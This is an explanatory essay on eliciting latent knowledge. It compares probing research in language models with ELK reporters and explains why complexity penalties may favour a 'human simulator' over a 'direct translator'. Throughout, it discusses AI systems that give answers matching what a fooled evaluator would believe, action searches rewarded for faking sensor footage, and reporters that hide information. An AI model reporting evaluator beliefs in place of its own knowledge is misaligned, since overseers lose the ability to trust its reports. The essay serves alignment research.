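# Reporter capacity in eliciting latent knowledge, and what research on probe complexity says about it

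## Probes, reporters and the worry they share

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a function to report what a machine-learning model believes about the world, including on questions where people cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in this form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. By then, researchers in natural language processing had spent several years on a similar but smaller question. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of language models, and they disagreed about whether a probe's success revealed something about the model or only about the probe.

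### Activations and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and these intermediate numbers are the network's activations. When a language model reads a sentence, each word has its own list of activations at every layer. This list, written h below, may contain thousands of unlabeled numbers.

A probe is a classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as part of speech or sentiment, from a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, still uses this definition. The activations the probe receives are called the representation. The model stays frozen, so training adjusts only the probe's parameters. The property need not be related to the model's task. In an example from *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the model judges the sentiment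 of a text and the probe predicts parts of speech.

The simplest common form is the linear probe:

ŷ = softmax(Ah + b)

For a task with 45 part-of-speech tags, the matrix A has 45 rows. Each row gives one tag a score by taking a weighted sum of the activations, b adds a fixed offset, and softmax turns the 45 scores into probabilities. A small multilayer probe puts one step in between (offsets left out):

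ŷ = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h))

W₁ computes new weighted sums, called hidden units. ReLU replaces every negative value among them with zero, and W₂ uses the results to compute a score for each tag.

A hidden layer lets a probe compute properties that a linear probe cannot. Suppose two activations, h₁ and h₂, are each either 0 or 1, and the property is that they differ. No threshold on a weighted sum of them can separate the two cases. Two hidden units can, because ReLU(h₁ − h₂) + ReLU(h₂ − h₁) equals 1 when the activations differ and 0 when they match. The probe makes this comparison itself, using the two values held in the representation.

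### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain ELK through an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. It has a camera and too many actuators for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The core of that system is the predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate predicted clips, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure executes the action sequence whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

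Some action sequences protect the diamond. Others replace it with a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera, and the footage looks just as good. The owner could install more cameras, but a sophisticated enough plan might defeat those too.

The predictor, however, forecast the footage correctly. To do so, its computation must somehow have reflected the tampering that made the diamond look undisturbed after a break-in. In this sense, Christiano and colleagues say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They don't define knowledge formally, but they give informal signs of it. One is that a feature of the predictor's computation robustly tracks the fact, and this correlation helps the predictor achieve low error. They set aside borderline cases because every method they examine already fails on clear ones.

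The reporter is a function trained to answer questions from the predictor's activations. In the most explicit version of the set-up, each training step takes an episode consisting of earlier footage, actions and later footage. A person poses a question that seems to have a clear answer, the reporter answers from the predictor's internal state z, and the person scores the answer:

loss = human score(before, actions, after, question, reporter(question, z))

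A good answer has zero loss. The diamond's actual location affects this expression only through what the person can infer from the footage and the actions. Training therefore has to use checkable questions, which people can label reliably. Christiano and colleagues suggest scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and viewers can follow everything that happens, including some clumsy attempts at tampering. But the owner wants the reporter to answer uncheckable questions, which people would get wrong or be unsure about.

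### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues explore what such training might produce by supposing that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. The two graphs need not match. The predictor might have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there, while the person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

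A direct translator is a reporter that maps the predictor's beliefs into human terms. In this example, it goes through the points in space, finds the diamond and sets the person's variable to match. A human simulator works out what a person would believe from the same observations. It takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor's state and runs the person's inference on them.

Suppose a robber takes the diamond from the pedestal and leaves, all in view of the camera, and the reporter is asked whether the diamond is still there. The direct translator reads from the predictor's variables that the diamond is in the robber's pack and answers no. The human simulator infers what a viewer of the footage would conclude and also answers no. Now suppose the robber first puts up a screen that shows the camera an undisturbed diamond, then steals the real one behind it. The direct translator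 still answers no, because the predictor's variables place the diamond in the pack, but the human simulator answers yes, because a viewer would see a diamond on the pedestal.

| Episode | What the footage shows | Where the diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Diamond on pedestal | On pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Visible theft | Robber taking it | In the robber's pack | No | No |
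| Theft behind a fake screen | Diamond on pedestal | In the robber's pack | No | Yes |

Only episodes like the quiet night and the visible theft can supply reliable training labels. The two reporters give identical answers on those episodes, so they have the same loss and training can't distinguish between them. Labelling errors would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces a person's mistakes and the direct translator does not. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume error-free labels and treat the equal loss as the harder problem. The same two terms are now used for language models. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), the direct translator reports what the model internally represents, and the human simulator reports what a judge would infer from limited evidence.

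### What a probe's accuracy might mean

Probing researchers came to their version of the worry through results that looked too good. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) ask whether a probe's high accuracy means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or just that the probe has learned the task.

A probe with enough parameters and examples could tag most text well even from a representation that preserves only which word it came from. It could learn a list, with "the" as a determiner and "eat" as a verb, so the grammar would be stored in the probe's weights. Hewitt and Liang state that if a representation loses nothing of the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Their results show that accuracy can do little to distinguish a representation that encodes grammar from a probe that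 has learned it. A linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly from the first layer of ELMo, a language model of the time. The same kind of probe reached 96.3% from a network whose layers for combining words in context had never been trained.

Hewitt and Liang also found errors that suggest a multilayer probe was building a feature of its own. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", it often tagged the word ending in -s as a plural proper noun, though the treebank tags it as singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They hypothesize that the multilayer probe detected signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and then combined them, much as the two hidden units above combined h₁ and h₂.

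Low accuracy is also hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues note, the information may be missing or the probe may not be expressive enough to extract it. Earlier researchers had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

### Capacity and complexity

The usual advice is to keep probes simple, which can mean low capacity or low complexity. Capacity is the range of functions that a probe or reporter could learn, given its form, size and training. Complexity is the size of one learned function or the resources it needs, under a stated measure such as bits, rank or running time.

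Researchers often gauge a network's capacity by what it can memorise. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that several successful architectures had enough effective capacity to memorise their training data, and probing researchers later adapted the idea in random-label tasks. But a network that can represent complicated functions may still learn a simple one. *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks* (2021) gives a clear example. If the inputs to ReLU are never negative, ReLU leaves them unchanged, so W₂ ReLU(W₁h) equals W₂W₁h, and W₂W₁ is a single matrix like the A of a linear probe. With 1,000 activations, 1,000 hidden units and 45 tags, the multilayer probe then computes the same function as the linear probe, using 1,045,000 weights instead of 45,000.

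Whether they are equally complex depends on the measure. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) counts the bits needed to transmit a probe's parameters. At equal precision for every weight, the multilayer version takes about 23 times as many bits. But the rank of the overall matrix, roughly the number of independent directions it uses, is the same for both.

A limit on capacity, such as a maximum of ten hidden units, rules out some functions before training begins. A regulariser leaves those functions available but adds a term to the training loss, so that training is more likely to find some solutions than others that fit equally well.

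### The two problems side by side

Probes and reporters are trained on labels from different sources. Probing researchers use treebanks, which are collections of sentences in which annotators have marked parts of speech and grammatical structure. Hewitt and Liang, for example, trained on 39,832 sentences of the Penn Treebank. An annotator's careful judgement about a part of speech is about as close to the truth as anyone can get, and the treebank includes such judgements for every sentence in the test set. A reporter's labels are judgements about footage, which can be wrong even when made carefully.

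Christiano and colleagues consider getting better labels by having a trusted person run the vault, try to fool the viewers and then record what really happened. A reporter that simulated an ordinary viewer would fail on those episodes. But a reporter that simulated a viewer who checked for every trick a human operator could devise would pass them all and still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands. After working through stronger versions, including AI assistance for the labellers, they conclude that better data alone is not enough and that training needs a regulariser or some other built-in preference.

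The unwanted solutions ignore similar things but do different harm. A memorising probe uses the identity of the word and ignores what the model has made of its context, much as the human simulator uses the footage and ignores what the predictor has inferred about the vault. But a probe that has learned the task can still tag nouns correctly, and the error is in what the researcher concludes about the representation. The human simulator gives wrong answers, always in the direction of what a viewer would believe. Heavy computation alone doesn't identify a reporter as a human simulator, because the direct translator also has to compute when it searches through the points in space, and the predictor may never have done that search.

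Complexity control does a different job in each field. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, train linear probes to minimise prediction error plus a penalty on the probe's weight matrix. They vary the strength of the penalty and plot accuracy against complexity for each representation. The result is a comparison of representations, and nobody needs the probes afterwards. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) interprets older habits along the same lines: small probes and small training sets were indirect ways of accounting for the effort that extraction takes. A regulariser for a reporter has the same algebraic form:

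total loss = answering loss + λ × C(reporter)

C is the chosen measure of complexity, and λ sets its weight in the total loss. The purpose here is to obtain one particular reporter, the direct translator. If the two reporters have equal answering losses, their totals differ by λ × [C(direct translator) − C(human simulator)]. Raising λ widens this difference without changing its sign, so the penalty favors whichever reporter is less complex under C. Christiano and colleagues describe cases in which that is the human simulator. A poor choice of C gives a researcher a misleading comparison between probes, and it leaves the vault's owner with the wrong reporter.

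A typical probing study tests its probe on held-out sentences from the same corpus and draws conclusions about the representation, whereas a reporter has to work beyond its training questions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) studies ELK with linear probes and names two shifts that a method must handle, one from easy questions to hard ones and the other from contexts where the model's output is truthful to contexts where it is not. The paper points out that where the output is truthful, a probe could fit the labels by finding either the correct answer or "what the model will output". Experimenters can test these shifts only with questions whose answers they know and withhold from the probe, because questions that experts really struggle with have no known answers to score against. The SmartVault makes the reporter's task harder,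 because its search procedure goes through many plans looking for one that will pass. If the reporter accepts well-faked footage, the search is rewarded for finding plans that fake it.

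## When simulating a human is simpler than reporting the model's beliefs

At first sight, a penalty on complexity should favour the direct translator. The human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, whereas the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, which gives the combination of the predictor's variables that matches each human concept. Christiano and colleagues start from this intuition and then argue that it breaks down once the predictor is large enough. Their argument has five steps:

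1. The direct translator and the human simulator answer every checkable question alike.
2. A complexity penalty therefore selects whichever of them is simpler.
3. The size of the human simulator depends only on the human's model of the world.
4. The size of the direct translator can grow with the predictor.
5. So past some size of predictor, the penalty selects the human simulator.

Suppose the owner wants to know how many people are in a room. If the predictor tracks solid objects, the translator has to specify which objects count as people. If the predictor tracks molecules, the translator also has to specify which arrangements of molecules form those objects, and a predictor that tracks atoms or fields would require still more layers of translation. The translator grows with each layer, but the simulator stays the same because the footage looks the same and a viewer draws the same conclusions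 from it. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is unrealistic and that the translator can't keep growing forever because the physical world has finite complexity. They think other mismatches between a predictor's concepts and a person's could have the same effect.

They expect essentially all methods of favouring simpler reporters to fail in the same way. These methods include weight decay, which penalises large weights, and early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted every detail.

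The argument is a counterexample, so it doesn't predict that the failure will happen. Christiano and colleagues use a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a plausible world where it would go wrong. One such world is enough to defeat a method, however unlikely that world is. They also suggest that a method might keep working at larger sizes for real networks than for tidy ones. As a caricature, they imagine a method that works for Bayes nets of up to 10⁹ parameters and might work for a real network of up to 10¹², because most of the network's parameters would not belong to a single model of the world.

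### Why correct answers cannot separate the two reporters

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the first step. It represents training as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what. Some nodes stand for facts about the environment, one for the agent's answer and one for its reward. An arrow from a fact to the answer means the agent can observe that fact. If the developers can't observe a fact, no arrow runs from it to the reward.

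In one of their examples, an agent judges whether code snippets are correct. Y is the truth, D is the agent's answer and E is a human engineer's verdict. The agent earns a reward of 1 when D = E and 0 otherwise. The engineer is always right on the training snippets. Other snippets, written to be deceptive, contain faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The paper distinguishes truthful answers from honest ones. An answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if y is the agent's own best guess, meaning that for every possible value ŷ,

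Pr_A(Y = y | what the agent sees) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | what the agent sees)

where Pr_A is the probability under the agent's model of the world. For capable enough agents the two properties coincide, provided that what the agent sees is enough to settle the question. The proof relies on an earlier theorem, under which an agent that acts almost optimally however its environment shifts must have an almost accurate causal model. Once that model gives the true answer a probability above one half, the agent's best guess is the true answer. So rewarding correct answers does reward honesty, wherever the developers can tell which answers are correct.

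The trouble comes from everywhere else. Consider two possible rewards:

R₁ = 1 if D is the most probable value of Y given what the agent sees, and 0 otherwise

R₂ = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

On the training snippets, the same answers are optimal under both. Now take an agent that maximises R₂ on all code, deceptive snippets included. It also scores perfectly on R₁ throughout training, so a training method that might return any agent with optimal training behaviour might return this one. Given a deceptive snippet, it repeats the engineer's mistake. Friedl and colleagues call it an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person. (If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, their result is harsher: every optimal agent is an evaluation simulator.)

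The proof is short because its main condition already assumes most of what the proof has to show. The condition is that the training method is "indifferent between robustly capable agents", meaning that, for all the developers know, it could return any agent that behaves optimally in training. Training could then produce a simulator, but the theorem doesn't establish how likely that is.

An agent in this formalism is also just a rule that assigns behaviour to each situation, with no weights, length or running time. A penalty on any of these uses information that the formalism leaves out, so a method with such a penalty may favour a translator over a simulator, or the reverse. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, as future work. Their theorem rules out certainty from behaviour alone but leaves open whether a complexity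 penalty would help. That depends on which reporter is smaller. The theorem does not help determine this because it assumes that the agent and the developers use the same set of variables, so the ambiguity arises even when translation would be trivial.

A newer training method is meant to reduce the ambiguity by varying the evaluator. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, the model learns to respond to evaluators of varying quality, and the developers then ask for the behaviour that would suit an ideal one. This gives the model evidence about how answers should change as evaluators improve, but training never includes the ideal evaluator. The model could extrapolate the trend to truthful answers, or it could give answers suited only to the best evaluator in training, and both would fit the training data. The method relies on networks tending to extrapolate, and the theorem doesn't establish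 how often they will.

### What a hard limit can do

Developers could impose a hard limit on capacity instead of a penalty. Suppose the limit is K bits, and training can find any reporter with a description no longer than that. Let C(T) and C(H) be the description lengths of the direct translator and the human simulator, in bits.

If the translator needs less capacity than the human simulator, any limit K with C(T) ≤ K < C(H) allows the translator and excludes the simulator. If the simulator needs less, no limit works, because any K large enough for the translator is also large enough for the simulator. If K is below both C(T) and C(H), training finds neither and returns whatever smaller function fits the labels best.

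The table applies four limits to two predictors, with invented sizes.

| Limit | Small predictor (translator 2 million bits, simulator 5 million) | Large predictor (translator 8 million bits, simulator 5 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million bits | Neither | Neither |
| 3 million bits | Translator only | Neither |
| 6 million bits | Both | Simulator only |
| 9 million bits | Both | Both |

A developer might find by experiment that a limit of 3 million bits works well for the small predictor. With the large predictor, the same limit would produce errors on checkable questions, so the developer would probably raise it. At 6 million bits the errors would disappear because the human simulator now fits, but the training scores would look the same as if the reporter had learned to report the model's beliefs. If both reporters fit within a limit, that limit can't be used to select between them.

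Comparing the translator only with the human simulator may also overstate the translator's chances, because other reporters compete with it. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* treats the human simulator as one example of a reporter that does its own reasoning instead of looking at the predictor. Such a reporter learns to answer questions at a human level, and there is no reason to expect it to succeed on harder ones. It need not copy a person faithfully. If a cruder set of rules also answers every checkable question correctly, C(H) is only an upper bound on the size of the translator's smallest competitor.

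### A worked example: the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues make their argument more precise with John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Some patterns stay still, some cycle through a few shapes, and a pattern of five live cells called a glider travels diagonally.

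In their example the grid is the whole world, and the predictor models it cell by cell. Its internal state is a probability distribution over histories of the grid that obey the rules and match the observations so far. People in this world see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they explain these counts with a short table of object types. An object of type D, for example, has size 5 and moves diagonally at speed 1. When two objects collide, they become an object of a catch-all type called Active, which emits a D on 2% of steps and decays into a small stationary object on 5%.

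Suppose every question asks for the probability that a certain object is at place x at time t. The direct translator looks up the cell pattern for that object and adds up the probability of the histories that contain it:

answer = Σ P(history), over histories with the object's pattern at x and t

The human simulator takes only the counts from each history and asks what a person would infer from them:

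answer = Σ P(history) × P_human(object at x and t | counts in that history), over all histories

Most of the translator's complexity is in its table of patterns, while most of the simulator's is in the human's account of how objects behave. The patterns are tiny in the ordinary Game of Life, but the objects people care about could be patterns with thousands or millions of cells. Listing a pattern takes space in proportion to its number of cells, whereas the description of its behaviour grows more slowly. For example, the description "moves orthogonally at speed 2" is no longer for a huge spaceship than for a small one.

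Some illustrative numbers show where the two costs cross. Let there be ten types of object, each filling a square of s by s cells, and let the translator spend one bit on each cell and 1,000 bits on everything else. Let the simulator spend 20,000 bits on the object table, the inference procedure and the reading of counts, plus 100 bits for each unit of s to allow for some growth. Then:

C(T) = 1,000 + 10s²

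C(H) = 20,000 + 100s

| Width of each object (s) | Cells per object | Translator (bits) | Simulator (bits) | Smaller reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 1,250 | 20,500 | Translator |
| 20 | 400 | 5,000 | 22,000 | Translator |
| 48 | 2,304 | 24,040 | 24,800 | Translator |
| 49 | 2,401 | 25,010 | 24,900 | Simulator |
| 100 | 10,000 | 101,000 | 30,000 | Simulator |

A complexity penalty selects the translator up to a width of 48 and the simulator from 49 onwards. Different constants would change where the switch happens, but it will happen at some width as long as the translator's penalty grows faster than the simulator's.

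The simulator's size depends on who writes the labels, because it has to reproduce their judgement. If AI assistants help people understand the world better, the simulator has more to reproduce. For example, raising its fixed size from 20,000 bits to 80,000 moves the crossing from 49 to 95. This helps for as long as human understanding keeps pace with the predictor. If there is a limit to what people can understand, even with help, a large enough predictor will pass it.

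### How a gap in size defeats extra tests

Once the simulator is much smaller than the translator, adding tests to the training may not help. In the example, the translator is 71,000 bits larger at a width of 100. If the simulator can pass an extra test by adding fewer than 71,000 bits, it is still simpler.

This pattern recurs in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which describes a contest held soon after the original report. The Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. A simulator gives the same answer for a safe diamond and a well-faked one, so one group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's state. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds a viewer would consider possible, then answers as if that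 world were real. Its answers vary, but they have no connection to what the predictor believes.

Another approach was to detect simulators by their contents. A reporter that contains a model of a person should be useful for predicting what people do, so training could penalise reporters that another model can easily adapt to that task. But a programmer can scramble a program so that it gives the same outputs while its workings are useless for anything else. A scrambled simulator is larger than a plain one but may still be smaller than the translator.

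The proposals that won prizes were harder to defeat. The most common kind rewarded a reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. To defeat these, the Alignment Research Center had to add the pessimistic assumption that a reporter could easily hide information for the second AI in details the footage does not determine. Its simplest example is what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

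These counterexamples show that a smaller dishonest reporter can exist, but not that ordinary training would find one. Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of adjusting a network's weights, seems especially unlikely to produce a scrambled simulator, but a complexity penalty gives no protection against one.

### Asking one question at a time

A general reporter has to translate every concept that people ask about. Christiano and colleagues consider training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for one exact question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. Each translator then needs to translate only a few concepts. They assume that narrowing the questions simplifies a human simulator much less, because a person's judgement about the diamond depends on everything else the person believes about cameras, robbers and solid objects.

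In the Game of Life example, a translator for one object takes 1,000 + s² bits at width s. If the simulator still takes 20,000 + 100s bits, it becomes simpler than the translator at a width of 197 instead of 49. Asking about only one object therefore postpones the problem without removing it, as Christiano and colleagues also conclude.

How much a complexity penalty helps depends on whether the simulator needs its whole model of the human. A person's answer about the diamond could draw on many beliefs, but in most scenes that people can check, it follows from whether the footage shows a diamond on the pedestal, so a small image classifier could get it right. The obvious remedy is to add scenes that the classifier gets wrong and people can still judge, such as one where a visible thief leaves a glass copy behind. Each added scene means the simulator needs more of its model of the human, so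 the quality of a reporter trained on a single question is limited by the variety of its training scenes.

A reporter that reliably answers only one narrow question would still be valuable. Christiano and colleagues suggest that developers could train a general reporter and require it to agree with the narrow reporters they trust.

### A predictor that already models people

The simulator in the Game of Life example includes its own model of a person. Many predictors would already have one, since people appear in camera footage and language models are trained to predict text that people wrote. A reporter with access to the predictor's model of a person can reuse it, and Christiano and colleagues think this is almost inevitable if the predictor and the reporter are trained together.

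Reusing the predictor's model of a person could make the simulator very small. The simulator would have to locate that model, give it the footage and the question, and read off the result. If that took 1,200 bits in the Game of Life example, the simulator would be smaller than the translator for ten objects only five cells wide, which takes 1,250 bits. The penalty could therefore select the wrong reporter even if the predictor were not enormous.

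However, a pointer may be more complex than it sounds. The predictor's model of people might run only when a person is in the scene, and it might depend on details such as how that person moves. To answer the reporter's question, this model would have to run on an imaginary viewer watching the footage. How easy this is might vary between networks.

Christiano and colleagues discuss in an appendix the possibility that the reporter reuses the predictor's model of people. They treat a simulator with its own model as the more basic problem, because a reporter that couldn't reuse the predictor's model could still build another, and this could still be simpler than translation. That seems right in theory, but for language models the reused simulator looks like the more immediate danger. A self-built simulator is simpler than the translator only when translation is very complex, while a reused one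 only requires the predictor to model people well, which language models are trained to do. Christiano and colleagues also advise against letting a reporter share the predictor's parameters just to learn from less data, since this might favour imitation.

### Can the translator be more complex than the predictor?

If the translator could grow without bound, training one would seem hopeless, however complex the simulator was. The Game of Life makes such growth look possible, because its rules fit in a sentence or two while a table of huge patterns could take millions of bits. But a predictor also needs to know which starting states are likely, and in a realistic world that includes everything it knows about people and their surroundings. Christiano and colleagues say that a reporter much simpler than its predictor appears to be the typical case, although they regard the opposite case as the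 worst one for ELK.

There is an argument that the opposite case can't really arise. Suppose a predictor counts as knowing a fact only if its computation uses that fact to predict better. Then the predictor already contains whatever picks the fact out, and the translator only has to connect it to the human concept. On this view, the translator should be no more complex than the relevant part of the predictor plus an amount that depends on the human's model. In the Game of Life, a translator could store a D object's size and motion instead of its cells, then use the rules to search for a pattern that fits. This translator would be short but might take a very long time to run.

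Christiano and colleagues explore a similar shortcut, which is to describe a diamond by a few known facts (it is rare, hard, sparkly and found in the earth's mantle) and then search for a function of the predictor's state that fits them. The human simulator also fits what people know about diamonds, so the description must somehow exclude it, and they aren't sure there is a simple way to do that.

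Even if the bound holds, it suggests only that training a predictor and a translator together might not be much harder than training the predictor alone. It doesn't show that the translator is simpler than the simulator, which is the comparison a complexity penalty makes. Suppose the translator is always a thousandth the size of the predictor and the simulator takes 100 million bits. If the predictor takes 10 billion bits, the translator takes 10 million and the penalty selects it. If the predictor takes a trillion bits, the translator takes a billion and the penalty selects the simulator.

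### How human-like are a model's concepts?

All of this depends on how much the predictor's concepts differ from ours. If a predictor had one variable for "the diamond is in the room", the translator would only have to read that variable, and the translator might stay small however large the predictor became.

Christiano and colleagues describe several ways the predictor's concepts could differ from people's. The predictor might work at a lower level than people do, as in the examples with atoms, but they think a mismatch that deep is unlikely. It might also work at a higher level, for instance by forecasting social trends from principles that never refer to what individual people believe. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the predictor's internal variables don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as a concept.

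"Eliciting Latent Knowledge", published in December 2021, describes how language models work as uncertain. It says they may mostly use human concepts that researchers have yet to locate, but that part of their computation may also be alien and have no short explanation. It also says that models might become harder to understand as they reach and pass human abilities. Because it was written about models far weaker than today's, it is better read as a statement of the question than as evidence about current systems.

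Some evidence favours simple translation. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites earlier work that used no labels on a language model's internal states, yet found directions in its activations from which a linear function recovers information related to truth. Such a function is small. For a layer with 4,096 activations, a linear reporter for one yes-or-no question needs 4,097 numbers, or about 66,000 bits at 16 bits each. If such functions kept working on questions people can't check as models grew, that would be strong evidence against the claim that translators must become complex. Success on questions people can check is much weaker evidence, because a direction that tracks human opinion would succeed there too.

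Even if a model uses human-like concepts, a translator that reports its beliefs may be no simpler than a reporter that simulates a human. The model might represent whether a statement is true along one direction and whether people believe it along another. Linear reporters for the two would have the same number of weights, so a penalty on that number would not favour either. Christiano and colleagues anticipate the simplest version of this problem, in which a researcher looking for a neuron that represents the diamond finds one that represents "human thinks there is a diamond". They suggest checking how the neuron relates to others in the network, which requires examining what the reporter reads as well as its size.

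## Information that is present, usable and used

A researcher checking what a reporter reads needs to distinguish at least three senses in which the predictor's activations can hold information about the diamond. The information is present if some function of the activations, however complicated, could recover it. It is usable if a function from some limited family could recover it. It is used if the predictor's forecasts depend on it.

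### Everything in the input is present

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a property Y with possible values y,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. H(Y | R) is the average entropy that remains for someone who knows the representation R, and the mutual information is the reduction:

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

If the diamond is equally likely to be on the pedestal or gone, and the predictor's activations fully determine which is true, the mutual information between the activations and the diamond's presence is 1 bit.

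Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that probing is an attempt to estimate this quantity. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so nobody can compute H(Y | R) directly, but a probe supplies a bound. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct answer, and

cross-entropy = H(Y | R) + average divergence of the probe's probabilities from the true ones

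Because the divergence is never negative, H(Y) minus the cross-entropy can only understate the mutual information, given enough test data, and a better probe understates it less. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always pick the best-performing probe, however complex it is. This contradicts Hewitt and Liang's preference for high selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a matched task with random labels. If probing estimates mutual information, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the answer.

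The trouble comes from the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. For any function f,

I(Y; f(R)) ≤ I(Y; R)

Processing can destroy information about Y but can't add any. A language model's representation is a function of the sentence, so it holds no more information about grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences share a representation, it also holds no less, because some function can turn the representation back into the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues consider this condition mild because there are only countably many sentences, while activations can take a continuum of values (they ignore rounding), so two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to have exactly the same representation. It follows that BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, holds exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. The argument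 doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to a network with random weights, as long as the network gives different sentences different representations.

Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence of their definition. They write that looking for syntax in these representations is "nonsensical", and that a perfect probe would teach researchers about language instead of about the model. Their experiments show that real probes are far from perfect. They trained deep probes on a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages and compared them with probes on fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. BERT yielded more information about parts of speech in only five languages, and never by more than 9% of the tags' entropy. In Turkish it yielded 0.13 bits less. BERT's representations can't actually contain less information than the fastText vectors, because the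 word can be recovered from them, but the probes had only limited training data from which to learn how to recover it. Pimentel and colleagues ask future researchers to define ease of extraction and don't attempt a definition themselves.

The inequality applies to the SmartVault too. In training, the labeller sees all the footage and actions from which the model computes its state. If O is these observations, Z is the state and D is the diamond's actual location, then I(D; Z) ≤ I(D; O), so in terms of mutual information the predictor has nothing about the diamond that the labeller lacks. This holds even when a plan has fooled the labeller, because the evidence was in what they saw. Christiano and colleagues imagine a plan that repeatedly accesses one location in memory, which can corrupt nearby locations and be the first step towards corrupting the camera. A labeller may notice those accesses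 without understanding their significance, but mutual information includes everything they could infer with unlimited thought.

### Computation makes information usable

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that depends on the reader's abilities. Let V be the family of functions that the reader may use. Each function f takes an input x and returns probabilities, and f[x](y) is the probability it gives to the value y. Then

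H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

E is the average over cases, inf is the lowest average that functions in V can reach or approach, and ∅ means the reader gets no input. I_V, or V-information, is how much the input helps the best reader in V. V must allow a reader to ignore the input, so I_V is never negative. If V contains every function, I_V is ordinary mutual information, so Pimentel and colleagues' argument is about a reader with unlimited capacity.

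The data-processing inequality fails for a limited reader. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and decrypted versions have the same mutual information with, say, the message's topic. But if V contains only ordinary language-processing functions, I_V is close to zero for the encrypted version and higher for the decrypted one, so decryption creates usable information.

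To illustrate, suppose the two activations from the probing example, h₁ and h₂, are each 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability, and Y is whether they differ. H(Y) is 1 bit and the activations determine Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe can do no better than give each answer a probability of 50% every time, which doesn't reduce the uncertainty about Y, so the V-information for linear probes is 0. If the model's next layer makes the same comparison as the multilayer probe and stores the result as h₃, a linear probe can read Y directly from h₃. The V-information then rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information remains 1 bit.

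Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use V-information to answer Pimentel and colleagues. Giving each sentence its own serial number preserves all the mutual information, but BERT's representation of the sentence is more useful. Pimentel and colleagues had inferred that probing has no clear point, whereas Hewitt and colleagues infer that estimating mutual information isn't its goal, because a representation's value comes from the computation that produced it. Using V-information makes every result depend on V. They treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property, for example linearly, and decline to say which family is correct.

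ELK fits this account well. The predictor and the viewer may have the same observations, but the predictor has already computed their consequences. For a family of reporters that can look up a location in the state but can't simulate a vault, I_V(Z → D) may be large while I_V(O → D) is near zero. This also gives a reason to limit a reporter's capacity, unrelated to the human simulator. A family large enough to contain a second predictor could get the same answers from raw footage, so the state would add nothing. Training such a reporter could mean solving the prediction problem again from a much smaller set of labels.

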